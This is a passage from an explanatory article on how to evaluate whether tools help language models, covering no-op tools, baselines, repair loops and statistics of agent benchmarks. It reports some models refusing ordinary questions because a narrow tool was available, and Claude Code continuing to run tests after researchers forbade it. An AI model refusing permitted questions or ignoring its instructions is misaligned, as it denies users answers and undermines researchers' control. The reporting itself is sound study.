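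For molecules and graphs, a program could answer the question outright, and its results easily made up for the overhead. For tables and mathematics, the tools returned only intermediate values that the model had to combine. Accuracy on the table questions was 17 points lower with working tools than with no tools, a comparison that doesn't depend on the empty tools.

Most of these tests used a simple loop in which the model wrote its tool calls as lines of text. Some models did better with their native interface, the tool-calling format their developers built in. On the table questions, Llama-3.1-8B used up its calls on empty tools in 61% of attempts with the simple loop, but in only 8% with its native interface. Qwen3-8B still did so in 44% of attempts with its native interface.

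Developers can sometimes avoid the tool-calling loop. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski put the tool's report directly in the prompt, every model scored at least 98% on the molecule questions. Phi-4 scored 75% when it had to call the tool itself, largely because it called it in only about half of its attempts. If a developer knows that every request of a certain kind needs a tool, it makes sense to run the tool first and include the result in the prompt.

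### Calling before reasoning

The tool format may also lead a model to reason less before answering. In the word-problem study, the prompt for plain reasoning had models write out their steps before the answer, while the tool prompt had them give the final answer first and a brief explanation after it. With the working calculator, the models averaged only 1.05 to 1.45 calls per problem. In 51% to 70% of their failures, depending on the model, they had completed too few successful calculations to solve the problem. A tool prompt that required a plan first might have prevented much of the loss.

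Zhang and colleagues also replaced the calculator with an oracle tool that returned the right answer whatever the query. This raised Qwen3-4B from 52.1% to 89.2% on the word problems and Qwen3-32B from 75.8% to 93.4%, both above plain reasoning. So these models could manage the format, and mainly failed to get the right calculation from the calculator. GPT-4.1-mini reached only 82.2%, more than eight points below plain reasoning, so it sometimes gave a wrong answer after receiving the right one. Removing the padding from the problems helped much less, adding at most four points for any model.

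The researchers then tried to recover some of the loss with a gate. When the model is about to answer, a small classifier estimates the probability that it should continue. If that probability is at least 5%, the harness prompts the model to check its work and call the calculator again. On new problems, this raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 50.6% to 69.1%. Also prompting the model to reason in words before the next call raised it to 74.9%, closing about three quarters of the gap to its accuracy with plain reasoning. This better version closed only 23% of the gap for Qwen3-32B and 5% for GPT-4.1-mini. Because the threshold is so low, a rule that always required another step might do about as well as the classifier.

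*Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) provides more direct evidence that missing reasoning lowers scores. On 100 hard competition problems, GPT-4o-mini scored 60% when it could write freely and 10% when it had to submit its answer through a function call, which it wrote without any reasoning beforehand. It scored 57% when the call was optional, but it made a call on only eight problems. A better test let the model reason in one turn and make the call in the next, and it scored 59%. Claude Haiku 4.5, whose interface allows text before a call, scored 88% with function calling and 87% without.

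A format can also use up the tokens available for an answer. Haiku's accuracy fell from 88.7% to 52.5% when Fan asked for a long, detailed JSON structure and limited replies to 2,048 tokens. Nearly half of the replies reached the limit. With a limit of 8,192 tokens, accuracy was 84.0%.

Recent commercial models seem to handle formats better. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) tested ten models, without tools, on reasoning questions they had to answer in formats such as JSON and XML. When software didn't enforce the format, each of the six open models lost between 0.9 and 6.6 points on average. GPT-5-nano, an older commercial model, lost 5.2, but Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4-nano gained one to three points. The open models recovered most of their loss when they reasoned first and formatted the answer afterwards. Fan found that Claude Opus 4.7 dropped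 from 96.2% to 91.0% on competition mathematics, but the difference was only seven problems out of 133 and could be due to chance.

The large losses on word problems don't reliably indicate how a calculator would affect a leading model today. Zhang and colleagues tested two small open models and a light commercial model from 2025, on problems that these models already solved well without help. A calculator could have added at most 15 points for any of them, and at most nine for the two stronger ones. But the results do show that the prompt and loop that come with a useful tool can lower accuracy by more than the tool raises it.

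Tools also give the model more to read. *Help or Hurdle?* (Song, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) connected six commercial models to 30 sets of tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking models to outside software. The models processed between 3.25 and 236.5 times as many input tokens as they did without tools, depending on the model and type of task. Accuracy fell by an average of 9.5% in relative terms, and fell most in code generation. The comparison has a serious weakness, because it includes only attempts in which a model called a tool, and models may call tools more often on harder questions. The extra input also included what the tools returned, so the drop in accuracy doesn't reflect only the effect of having tools available.

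### Questions that models stop answering

Sometimes a model declines to answer an easy question because it has a tool for something else. Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Get in the Way*, wrote 500 pairs of questions across ten subjects, with one tool per subject. One question in each pair needed the tool, and the other needed only general knowledge of the same subject. The geography tool, for example, looked up data about places, which a model needed for the current population of Nagpur but not for the capital of Australia.

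Six models answered the general-knowledge questions with and without the tool available. The prompt did not tell them whether to use it. The share of correct answers fell from 98.2% without the tool to 63.5% with it.

| Model | Correct without the tool (%) | Correct with the tool available (%) | Attempts that called the tool (%) | Correct with the tool and an added instruction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
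| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 99.4 | 23.4 | 7.8 | 64.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.6 | 59.4 | 19.4 | 93.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8 | 65.6 | 26.0 | 93.4 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 95.8 | 94.6 | 2.4 | 95.2 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 99.6 | 100.0 | 16.0 | 97.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94.8 | 38.0 | 76.0 | 83.6 |

Needless calls can't explain most of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's 76-point drop. The model called the tool in only 7.8% of attempts, so even if every call led to a failure, calls would account for less than eight points. It correctly identified an anemometer, an instrument that measures wind speed, when it had no tool, but with a weather tool available it replied that it could only provide weather information. It seems to have treated the tool's purpose as a limit on what it was allowed to discuss.

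More of Llama 3.3 70B's failures probably had a different cause, since it called the unneeded tool in 76% of attempts. The tool hardly affected GPT-OSS 20B and Grok 4.1 Fast. Size and general ability don't explain the difference, because GPT-OSS 20B is fairly small and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost about a third of its answers.

Paturi and colleagues suggest that the effect is strongest when the tool's function is close to the question. The median model answered only 37% of questions about indefinite integrals when it had a tool for definite ones. But a unit converter is just as close to the question of how many metres are in a kilometre, and the median model answered 91% of questions on that subject.

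The models answered 1,056 questions correctly without the tool but incorrectly when it was available. After an earlier, successful use of the tool in the same conversation, they answered 410 of these correctly again, but got another 232 wrong that they had answered correctly both with and without the tool available. The researchers ran each question only once per condition, so some of these changes may be chance.

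A short instruction helped much more. It told the models that tools are optional and don't limit what they may answer, and that they should answer directly when no tool fits the question. Average accuracy rose from 63.5% to 88.0%, which recovered about 70% of the loss.

The instruction could also lead models to skip a tool they needed. On questions that required the tool, GPT-OSS 20B called it in 72.4% of attempts, down from 94.4%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell from 95.4% to 86.8%. Accuracy on these questions fell for four of the six models, but it rose from 78.8% to 95.8% for Flash-Lite and from 35.0% to 87.2% for Llama. Those two gains raised the six-model average from about 80% to 88%. For most developers with narrow tools, an instruction like this seems worth testing both on questions that need the tool and on questions that don't.

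These scores count refusals and wrong answers alike, although a refusal usually does less harm because the user can see that the model has not answered. The study gave each model a single narrow tool. An assistant with many tools, or with a prompt that describes a broader role, may be less likely to act as if it can discuss only one subject. None of the models is among the current leaders, so the size of the effect in newer systems is uncertain.

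### Right answers with weaker reasoning

A tool may also weaken a model's reasoning while improving its answers. Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2025), in *From Proof to Program*, call this tool-induced myopia, in which the model focuses on what its code can compute and skips the argument the problem requires.

Seven models attempted 1,000 competition mathematics problems, chosen because Python would help but wouldn't be enough to solve them. With a code interpreter, their average accuracy rose from 37.8% to 43.3%. The largest gain was o4-mini's, which rose 19.3 points, from 45.1% to 64.4%.

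A separate assessment of the reasoning covered only solutions with correct final answers. GPT-5, acting as judge, rated the solutions written without the interpreter better in 52.4% of comparisons. Solutions written with it left out 48.8% of the steps in a reference solution, compared with 46.2% for those written without it. A model trained to grade individual steps also scored them lower, at 71.1% compared with 76.7%.

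The results behind these averages vary widely between models. GPT-5 slightly preferred o4-mini's solutions with the interpreter, by 50.9% to 49.0%. Claude Opus 4 had the second-largest gain in accuracy, 12.5 points, and GPT-5 preferred its solutions with the interpreter by 58.6% to 41.3%. GPT-5's preference for solutions without the interpreter was strongest for GPT-4.1-mini, whose accuracy fell by 1.3 points with the interpreter. So the models that gained most in accuracy weren't the ones whose reasoning GPT-5 judged to have suffered most, although the other two measures got worse for both o4-mini and Claude Opus 4.

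The measures also have weaknesses. A valid solution that takes a different route from the reference will appear to be missing steps. The researchers hand-checked the ten most suspicious solutions from each model and found tool-induced myopia in 54.3% of them, so this figure isn't an estimate of how common it is overall. Reasoning got worse as the number of tool calls rose, but harder problems may cause both.

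In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Flash used a script to find the right answer but didn't prove it. The task was to find every set of six consecutive positive integers that can be split into three pairs so that two of the pairs' products add up to the third. The model's script found three sets, starting at 1, 2 and 6. The model concluded that these were probably the only ones because the script had found no others. But a search up to some limit can't rule out sets of larger numbers. A short argument rules them out, because when the smallest number is greater than 6, any two of the products add up to more than the third.

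If a user needs only the answer, accuracy matters more than the quality of the explanation, and six of the seven models were at least slightly more accurate with the interpreter. A model already loses marks on a test of final answers when its search misses a solution. The reasoning matters when the user needs a proof, or can judge an answer only by following the steps. It may also matter when new problems differ from those in the test, for example if more of them have solutions outside the range that the model's code searches.

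Asking for better reasoning can also reduce accuracy. When Fatahi Bayat and colleagues prompted GPT-4.1 to treat code and its results only as hints, GPT-5 chose the new solutions over the old ones in 52.7% of comparisons. But accuracy fell from 27.0% to 25.1%, close to the 24.6% GPT-4.1 scored without an interpreter. Training the model on pairs of stronger and weaker solutions worked better. GPT-5 chose the new solutions in 58.2% of comparisons, and accuracy was 27.6%.

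## Choosing a fair comparison

Whether a tool seems to help can depend on what the evaluator compares it with. In the word-problem experiment by Zhang and colleagues, accuracy was higher with a working calculator than with a no-op tool, but lower than with plain reasoning. A developer who saw only the first comparison would add a calculator that makes the answers less accurate.

### Gains that come from something else

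A tool can also get credit for gains that come from a better prompt. In *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, Arimbur (2026) had models correct their programs after failed tests, keeping the tests the same but varying the wording of the request. After two rounds of correction, Llama 3.3 70B had gained 12.2 points over its first attempts when the prompt told it to reason through the error step by step, and 6.7 points when the prompt simply asked for a fix.

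Extra attempts can also make a tool look helpful. Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, gave a small Qwen model 378 short programming tasks. It solved 56.6% on the first try and 68.8% after up to eight retries in which it saw its failed program and the test output, a gain of 12.2 points. When Verma instead sent the original prompt again without mentioning the failure, the model reached 74.9%.

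Using more tokens can also make a model's output more correct. In *Interaction Scaling* (2026), a model solved 11 of 15 hard coding tasks with a single answer. With a harness that reviewed its proposed programs, it solved 14 but used almost twice as many tokens. When the model worked alone but reasoned for longer, it solved 13, using more tokens than it did with the harness. Most of the apparent gain therefore didn't require the harness, and the remaining difference of one task may be chance.

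Extra training is harder to spot. Lin and Xu trained a model to use an interpreter and seem to have compared it with a version that had no extra training.

### The Google comparison of 2023

Jacovi, Caciularu and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Tool-Assisted Generation Strategies*, tried to remove such advantages. At the time, developers often taught a model to use a tool by putting a few worked examples in its prompt. Papers that proposed new ways of doing this usually reported gains over models without tools. The researchers, mostly at Google, compared five of these strategies:

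- **SelfAsk** breaks a question into simpler ones and looks up each of them.
- **Inline** lets the model write a tool call in the middle of its answer, then inserts the result.
- **Interleaving** runs a search on every reasoning step, whether or not the model asks for one.
- **Check & Fix** waits until the model has written its reasoning, then searches for each step and corrects those that the results don't support.
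- **RARR** turns the claims in a finished answer into questions, looks them up, and rewrites the claims that disagree with what it finds.

The models were GPT-3, Flan-UL2 and two sizes of Flan-PaLM. They used Google Search on two sets of knowledge questions, StrategyQA and MuSiQue, and a calculator on two sets of numerical questions, GSM8K and DROP. Inline and Check & Fix worked with both tools, and the other three only with search. Each prompt contained three, five or seven worked examples. The researchers wrote the examples themselves, because the models might have seen published ones in training. The researchers ran 342 experiments in all.

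They also used more than one no-tool baseline. One was ordinary step-by-step reasoning. In the others, the model received the SelfAsk or Inline prompt with the tool switched off and wrote the tool's output itself.

The table shows which approach had the best average score for each model and dataset.

| Model | StrategyQA | MuSiQue | GSM8K | DROP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | No tool | Inline | Check & Fix | No tool |
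| Flan-PaLM-540B | No tool | RARR | No tool | No tool |
| Flan-PaLM-62B | No tool | Check & Fix | Inline | No tool |
| Flan-UL2-20B | No tool | No tool | Inline | No tool |

A no-tool baseline won in 10 of the 16 cases. The winner was the Inline prompt with the tool switched off in six of those cases and ordinary reasoning in the other four, so a study with only one of these baselines would often have made the tools look better. Tools came first in six of the eight cases on MuSiQue and GSM8K. Some of these wins may be luck, since the researchers ran each combination only once and several search strategies competed on MuSiQue.

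Using tools also took 5 to 10 times as many prompt tokens and 2 to 5 times as many generated tokens, according to Jacovi and colleagues. The range was wider for individual strategies. With GPT-3 and search, Check & Fix increased the average prompt from 353 tokens to 3,839. With Flan-PaLM-540B and a calculator, Inline increased it only from 801 to 1,083.

Models called the tools in 70% to 80% of cases under SelfAsk and more than 90% under the other strategies, so failure to call them doesn't explain the result. Tools also didn't generally help more on questions involving obscure subjects or large numbers, where one would expect the largest gains.

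The researchers examined 50 wrong answers from the tool conditions. In about 60% of the search errors, the model sent the tool a wrong input. In 10%, the search returned a wrong or irrelevant passage, and in 30%, the model drew a wrong conclusion from a good result. With the calculator, about 80% of errors came from wrong inputs and 20% from wrong conclusions. These percentages are rough because the 50 answers were split between two tools, but better search results alone would have fixed few of these errors.

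Jacovi and colleagues also listed five mistakes in earlier evaluations:

1. Changing the tool and the strategy for using it at the same time, so that nobody can tell which one mattered.
2. Forcing the no-tool baseline to follow the tool strategy's format, when another prompt might suit it better.
3. Testing only one model.
4. Testing only one prompt and one set of worked examples.
5. Ignoring the cost of the additional tokens.

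### What later models changed

In a 2024 summary, *Few-shot tool-use doesn't really work (yet)*, Jacovi suggested that training models to use tools was more promising than showing them examples in a prompt. This has proved right for many tasks. Kale found that models with built-in search now gain 14 to 33 points on some factual questions, so the 2023 result is no longer a good guide to whether search helps.

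Findings about token use have also changed. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) reports that token use with and without code execution was similar, within about 35%, because models with the tool wrote shorter chains of reasoning, so extra tokens can't easily explain the gains it found. *TIDE-Bench* (2026) found that tool calls on mathematics problems could save tokens while improving accuracy only slightly.

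Two other findings have held up better. Models still write poor requests, which were among the main causes of failed searches in Kale's study. Results also still vary between models, even when the measure is cost. *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (2026) replaced coding agents' usual tools with a single tool for running code. On SWE-bench, this cut Codex's cost by 19.9% but raised Claude's by 14.4%, though the increase wasn't statistically significant.

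### A ladder of conditions

Comparing the same model with and without a tool shows the tool's total effect. To find out where that effect comes from, an evaluator can add the tool's parts one at a time.

| Condition | What the model receives | What the change from the previous row measures |
|---|---|---|
| Best no-tool prompt | The task, with the prompt that works best without tools | – |
| Tool forbidden | The agent's usual prompt and loop, with this tool blocked | The rest of the agent's set-up |
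| Tool described but unusable | The tool's description and format, but no way to call it | The longer prompt and the format |
| No-op tool | A tool it can call that returns nothing useful | Making calls and depending on their results |
| Real tool | The tool's actual returns | The information returned |
| Oracle tool | The right answer, whatever the request | What better requests and returns could still add |

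To decide whether to use a tool, a developer mainly needs to compare the real tool with the best no-tool prompt. The other conditions help to explain a disappointing result. The developer should choose the no-tool prompt on a separate set of tasks, because picking the highest-scoring of several prompts on the test itself favours the baseline. The developer should put as much effort into the prompt for the tool condition.

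Researchers who tell a model not to use a tool need to check that it complies. Claude Code kept trying to run tests after Lin and colleagues had told it not to. They repeated part of the experiment with test commands blocked, and they also did a separate analysis of only the issues on which it had obeyed. On Verified, limiting the analysis to those issues increased the measured loss from forbidding execution from 3 points to 4.8. However, this leaves out the issues on which the agent was most likely to run code, so the experiment with blocked commands is better evidence.

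Instructions that limit access to a tool can also encourage its use. For example, the prompts that limited the agents to one or three test runs also told them, "Unused budget is wasted opportunity!"

The no-op condition is the hardest to interpret because a model may depend on a result that never comes. Zhang and colleagues also required a tool call at the start of each interaction, so their no-op condition measures the harm from having to call a broken tool. To measure the harm from merely having a tool available, the evaluator should make the call optional.

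The same conditions can help diagnose individual errors. Of the word problems that GPT-4.1-mini got wrong with the calculator, it also got 30% wrong by plain reasoning. On HotpotQA, the figure was 63%. A better tool prompt might therefore fix many of the word-problem errors, but fixing most of the HotpotQA errors probably requires better evidence or a better model.

### Spending the same budget without the tool

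An equal-budget comparison gives the model without the tool the resources that the tool would have used, as longer reasoning or as more samples. Samples can be surprisingly effective. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is:

**1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>**

If a model has a *p* = 0.3 chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in *k* = 3 attempts is about 66%. A repair loop that allows three attempts should therefore have to beat 66%, not 30%. In practice the baseline is usually lower than 66%, because a model that fails a hard problem once is likely to fail it again.

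More samples help only if something can pick out the right one. In studies of code repair, that is usually a test runner, which both the repair method and the baseline use. These studies therefore measure how much the details of a failure help beyond a pass or fail result, not the value of having tests at all. A baseline without tests would need another way to choose between samples, such as taking the most common answer.

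Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023), in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, made this comparison with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Code Llama. After a program failed its tests, the model explained the fault and wrote a new version. The researchers counted every program, original or repaired, against the budget. Variety among the first programs mattered more than repeated repair. On a set of harder problems, GPT-4 did 1.05 times as well as fresh sampling when it wrote 10 programs and repaired each failure once, but 0.97 times as well when it wrote two programs and tried 10 repairs of each.

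Poor explanations were a large part of the problem. For 40 of GPT-4's failed programs, the researchers replaced its explanations with ones written by human programmers, and the share of repairs that passed rose from 33.3% to 52.6%.

Verma's more detailed follow-up experiment separates the effect of seeing the failed program from the effect of the test output. The table shows the share of tasks solved after up to eight retries.

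| What the retry prompt added | 1.5B model (%) | 3B model (%) | 7B model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (a fresh attempt) | 74.9 | 77.8 | 82.0 |
| The failed program and a notice that it was wrong | 68.8 | 70.9 | 80.2 |
| The failed program and the test output | 68.8 | 73.5 | 81.0 |
| The same, with an instruction to diagnose the failure first | 68.8 | 74.3 | 82.8 |

The test output made no significant difference for any model size. Showing the two smaller models the failed program made their results worse, probably because they tended to copy it. Between 33% and 68% of retries were nearly identical to the previous attempt, compared with 2% to 14% of fresh attempts. Li and Li saw the same copying with Lean proofs.

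Stronger models may do better with repair than with fresh samples. Arimbur compared up to five rounds of repair with five fresh samples. Llama 3.1 8B solved more problems with fresh samples (79.9% against 76.8%), but Llama 3.3 70B solved more with repair (93.3% against 90.9%), as did Llama 4 Scout. Qwen3 32B tied. The 70B model's lead is only four problems, and the two methods also used different sampling settings. Repair used 11% to 54% fewer tokens, but it stopped once a program passed, while fresh sampling always drew five samples. When Verma let both methods stop early, fresh attempts used the fewest tokens at every model size. *LEAP* provides better evidence for feedback, since Gemini 3.1 Pro proved far more theorems by revising than by making many more independent attempts.

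The choice of budget can also affect the result. In *Does Fault Localization Beat a Fresh Attempt?*, Jha (2026) had models of 26 to 32 billion parameters rewrite only the lines that the failing tests pointed to. About 4% of these edits succeeded, compared with 10% of fresh attempts. But an edit took 22 tokens on average and a fresh attempt took 371, so a model could make about 16 edits with the tokens needed for one new program. Sixteen edits repaired 6.8% of the programs, still fewer than the 10.1% solved by a single fresh attempt. The models didn't see the test output, so the study shows only that knowing where to edit was not enough.

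### A worked example: adding a linter

Suppose a team wants to know whether a linter would make its coding agent's patches more correct. The agent can already edit files and run tests. A reasonable design has four main conditions:

- **Current agent:** The team uninstalls the linter, since an agent with a shell could otherwise run it unasked.
- **Self-review:** The harness asks the agent to reread and revise its patch, with about as many rounds and tokens as the linter condition uses.
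- **Placebo warnings:** The agent receives realistic warnings about randomly chosen lines. An empty return wouldn't work as a no-op here, because it is also what a linter returns when it finds no problems.
- **Real linter:** The agent receives the actual warnings.

For patches that still fail, the team can add an oracle condition, in which a short message describes the real fault.

The tasks should be recent issues from the team's own projects, with grading tests that the agent can't see. The team shouldn't select issues based on whether the linter flags something in them, since that would favour the linter. Every condition should cover the same issues, preferably with at least two models.

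The primary measure should be the share of patches that pass the grading tests, and the team should settle on it before running anything. The number of remaining warnings is a poor substitute because the agent is working to remove them. The team should also record repairs, breaks and total tokens per issue. The linter's share of those tokens is hard to measure. *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (2026) explains that a local tool uses no tokens to run, but its output re-enters the model's context, and the tokens this adds can only be estimated within bounds.

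| Result | Likely meaning | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| The linter beats all three other conditions | The warnings help the agent find real faults | Keep the linter |
| The linter and self-review gain equally | A second look helps, and the warnings add little | Use the cheaper one |
| Warnings fall, but correctness doesn't change | The code is tidier but no more correct | Keep the linter only for tidiness |
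| The linter and the placebo both do harm | Responding to warnings breaks working code | Send the warnings to human reviewers |
| Only the real linter does harm | Some rules lead to bad changes | Find those rules and turn them off |
| Only the oracle message helps | The agent can fix these faults, but the linter doesn't find them | Invest in better tests |

For example, if the current agent solves 60% of the issues, 64% with self-review and 65% with the linter, a before-and-after test would show a five-point gain from adding the linter. At most one of those points seems to come from its warnings. Showing only that the linter beats a placebo of false warnings would prove little, because the false warnings may make the agent worse.

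### Models trained to use the tool

One objection to these designs is that a model that learned to rely on a tool may do badly without it because it had little practice working alone during training. The comparison would then make the tool look more useful than it is. Guo and colleagues accept this objection and treat their agents' results without tools as a diagnostic rather than a matched control.

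The objection matters less for a team deciding whether to switch a tool on, because the team has to use the model as it is, including any weakness it has without the tool. The objection matters much more for a claim that tools extend what models can do. That is why Guo and colleagues also trained their separate text-only reasoner, using 53,000 worked examples and then 30,000 practice questions.

| Benchmark | DeepEyesV2 with tools (%) | DeepEyesV2, tools forbidden (%) | Separately trained model (%) |
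|---|---|---|---|
| ChartQA | 88.1 | 83.3 | 83.4 |
| TreeBench | 41.5 | 33.1 | 42.2 |
| MathVerse | 52.2 | 48.6 | 51.6 |

On TreeBench, the agent scored more than eight points higher with tools than with tools forbidden, but a separately trained model without tools did as well as the agent with them. The handicap of taking away the agent's tools could therefore explain the whole difference. On ChartQA, both versions without tools scored almost five points below the agent with tools, so a handicap is a less likely explanation there. Across all the questions on which DeepEyesV2 called a tool, the choice of baseline made little difference. The tools' net effect was −0.1 points against the agent with tools forbidden and −0.8 points against the separate model.

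Comparing DeepEyesV2 with a separately trained model can show that a similar model reaches the same scores without tools, but not whether DeepEyesV2 needed a tool for a particular question. The comparison also can't isolate the effect of tool training, because the two models' training differed in other ways. If the model without tools does worse, the reason may be a poorer training recipe.

A better experiment would train two copies of one model, one with the tool and one without, on the same questions and with the same amount of computing. It would then test both copies with and without the tool. This would help distinguish the effect of training from the effect of the tool. The match would still be imperfect, because worked examples with tool calls can't be identical to those without. Most teams can't retrain a commercial model, so their best option is to try several no-tool prompts and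 give each the budget that the tool would have used.

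## Noise, sample size and independent grading

Even a fair comparison can mislead if the result is due to chance or the grading is faulty. In the linter example, the scores for the linter and self-review differed by only one point. Before crediting that point to the warnings, the team needs to know how much the score varies between repeated runs of the same setup.

### Why two runs solve different tasks

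In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran three open models in two agent frameworks on all 500 issues of SWE-bench Verified. They repeated each set-up ten times, for 60,000 attempts in all. The resolve rate differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between the best and worst of ten identical runs, depending on the set-up. In one framework, Qwen3-32B resolved 21.4% of the issues in its worst run and 26.4% in its best. A developer who added a useless tool between those two runs would have seen a five-point gain that was due to chance.

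Models normally choose each token partly at random. Setting the "temperature", which controls this randomness, to zero makes the model always choose the most likely token. The runs still differed at temperature zero because tiny rounding differences in the server's arithmetic can change which token is most likely.

A single different token can change whether a model solves a task. In two runs at temperature zero, Qwen3-32B had to add a method to Django's `Paginator` class, and its reasoning was identical for the first 93 tokens. In the first run, it then planned to search for the class. It searched a single file and later inserted the method in the wrong place, which broke the file's syntax. In the second run, it planned to check the source code, searched a whole directory, looked at more of the code and solved the issue.

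A model can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. DeepSWE-preview, a version of Qwen3-32B trained for coding, resolved 34.4% of the issues on average in one framework. Bjarnason and colleagues estimate that in five attempts it would solve 52.9% of them at least once but only 15.5% every time, so its results would vary between attempts on more than a third of the issues.

Tasks that a model solves only some of the time produce apparent repairs and breaks even when a tool does nothing. If a model has a 50% chance of solving a task with or without the tool, there is a 25% chance that it solves the task only with the tool (an apparent repair) and a 25% chance that it solves it only without (an apparent break). Twenty such tasks would give about five of each.

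Evaluators need repeated runs before they can credit a tool with success on a particular task. Suppose a model solves a task half the time, with or without the tool. With three runs per condition, there is a 1 in 64 chance that it fails every time without the tool and succeeds every time with it. With five runs, the chance is 1 in 1,024. Evaluators can also estimate how much change to expect from chance alone by running the no-tool condition twice and counting the tasks whose results differ.

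### Discordant pairs and McNemar's test

Lin and colleagues compared Claude Code with and without execution on 100 issues from SWE-bench Verified. It solved six issues only without execution and nine only with it. These 15 issues are discordant pairs, meaning tasks that the model solves under exactly one of the two conditions. The other 85 had the same outcome under both.

McNemar's test asks how surprising a split of six to nine would be if the tool made no difference overall. In that case, each of the 15 discordant pairs is equally likely to favour either condition, like the toss of a fair coin. The chance of six or fewer heads in 15 tosses is:

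**(1 + 15 + 105 + 455 + 1,365 + 3,003 + 5,005) / 2<sup>15</sup> = 9,949 / 32,768 ≈ 0.304**

The numbers in brackets count the ways to get zero heads, one head, and so on up to six. A nine-to-six split the other way would be just as surprising, so the test doubles the result to give *p* = 0.607. A useless tool would produce a split at least this uneven about 61% of the time.

Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, found that this exact version is too cautious. Its false-alarm rate is meant to be at most 5%, but in their calculations it was below 4% even with 100 pairs. They recommend the "mid-*p*" version, which here subtracts the probability of the observed split, 5,005/32,768, from the *p*-value and gives 0.454, leaving the conclusion unchanged.

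With 15 discordant pairs, the exact test gives *p* < 0.05 only if the split is at least 12 to 3, which is a net gain of nine points on 100 tasks. A significant gain reported in a study of this size is therefore probably an overestimate, unless the tool is very good.

### How many tasks are enough

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of tasks a comparison needs. Score each task +1 if the model solves it only with the tool, −1 if only without, and 0 otherwise. If *V* is the variance of these scores and δ is the net gain to detect, the number of tasks is:

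***n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × *V* / δ²**

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, and the 0.84 to 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the gain if it is real. If the tool repairs 9% of all tasks and breaks 6%, then 15% of tasks are discordant and the true net gain is three points. The average squared score is 0.15 and the average score is 0.03, so *V* = 0.15 − 0.03² = 0.1491. The formula gives 7.85 × 0.1491 / 0.0009, or about 1,300 tasks.

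Even SWE-bench Verified has only 500 tasks, and Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, has fewer than 100. Under the same assumptions, a study with 500 tasks would detect the three-point gain about 41% of the time, and one with 100 tasks about 12% of the time.

The share of discordant pairs varies with the model and the change being tested. When Chen and colleagues told four models to write more or fewer tests, between 8% and 21% of the issues were discordant. The table shows how much this variation matters.

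| True net gain | Tasks needed if 8% are discordant | If 15% are | If 21% are |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 1,560 | 2,940 | 4,110 |
| 3 points | 690 | 1,300 | 1,820 |
| 5 points | 240 | 460 | 650 |

Running each task several times reduces the number of tasks needed, but only up to a point. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates two sources of noise. Prediction noise comes from a model answering the same question differently each time, and averaging over several runs reduces it. Data noise comes from the choice of questions, which may happen to suit one condition better, and only adding more questions reduces it.

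Suppose that prediction noise accounts for two thirds of *V* in the three-point example. Raising the number of runs per task in each condition from one to five then cuts the required number of tasks from 1,300 to about 610. More runs can't reduce it below about 430. Five runs on 610 tasks also take more than twice as many attempts as one run on 1,300, so adding tasks is more efficient than repeating runs when new tasks are available.

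Comparing results task by task also helps. According to Wang, if an evaluator compares only overall scores, two models that each solve about half of HumanEval's 164 programming problems must differ by about 11 points before the difference can be distinguished from noise. Comparing them task by task reduces this to about 8 points, and also averaging over many runs reduces it to between 2 and 4.

Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a two-point improvement takes about nine full runs of each agent, while detecting a one-point improvement takes 36. Those figures account only for prediction noise, so they apply to the same 500 issues and don't show whether the improvement would carry over to other issues.

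The formula also assumes that tasks are independent. Miller gives the example of a benchmark that repeats the same mathematics questions in several languages. Accounting for the repetition raised the standard error, a measure of uncertainty in the score, from 0.86 to 1.62 points. SWE-bench has a similar structure because all its issues come from 12 projects, so a tool that suits one large project could appear to help with many separate tasks.

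### No significant difference and no important difference

In *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) explain how an equivalence test can distinguish a negligible effect from a study that was too small to detect an important one. The researcher first sets a margin, the smallest difference that would matter in practice, and then runs two one-sided tests, one for a gain larger than the margin and one for a loss that large. If the tests rule out both at the 5% level, the conditions are equivalent for practical purposes. This is the same as checking whether the whole 90% confidence interval lies within the margin.

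For Claude Code on Verified, six discordant pairs went against execution and nine favored it. A standard calculation from these counts gives a 90% interval from a loss of 3.4 points to a gain of 9.4. With Lin and colleagues' margin of five points, the data rule out an important loss from execution but not an important gain. For Codex, the counts were one and three. Lin and colleagues report an interval from −0.8 to +4.8 points, just inside the margin, but the calculation used for Claude Code gives −1.3 to +5.3, just outside it. Their one finding of equivalence therefore depends on which calculation is used.

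Showing equivalence can take as many tasks as showing a difference. If 15% of tasks are solved only with the tool or only without it, and the tool has no net effect, an 80% chance of establishing equivalence requires about 510 tasks for a margin of five percentage points and about 1,430 for a margin of three.

The right equivalence margin depends on the decision. A team that could halve its costs by switching off a tool might accept a loss of two points, while a team whose errors are expensive might not. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, recommends specifying the margin in advance, since a researcher who has seen the data can choose one that gives the result they want. With a very large sample, a gain that lies within the margin, and is therefore too small to matter, can still be statistically significant.

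### The wording of the prompt

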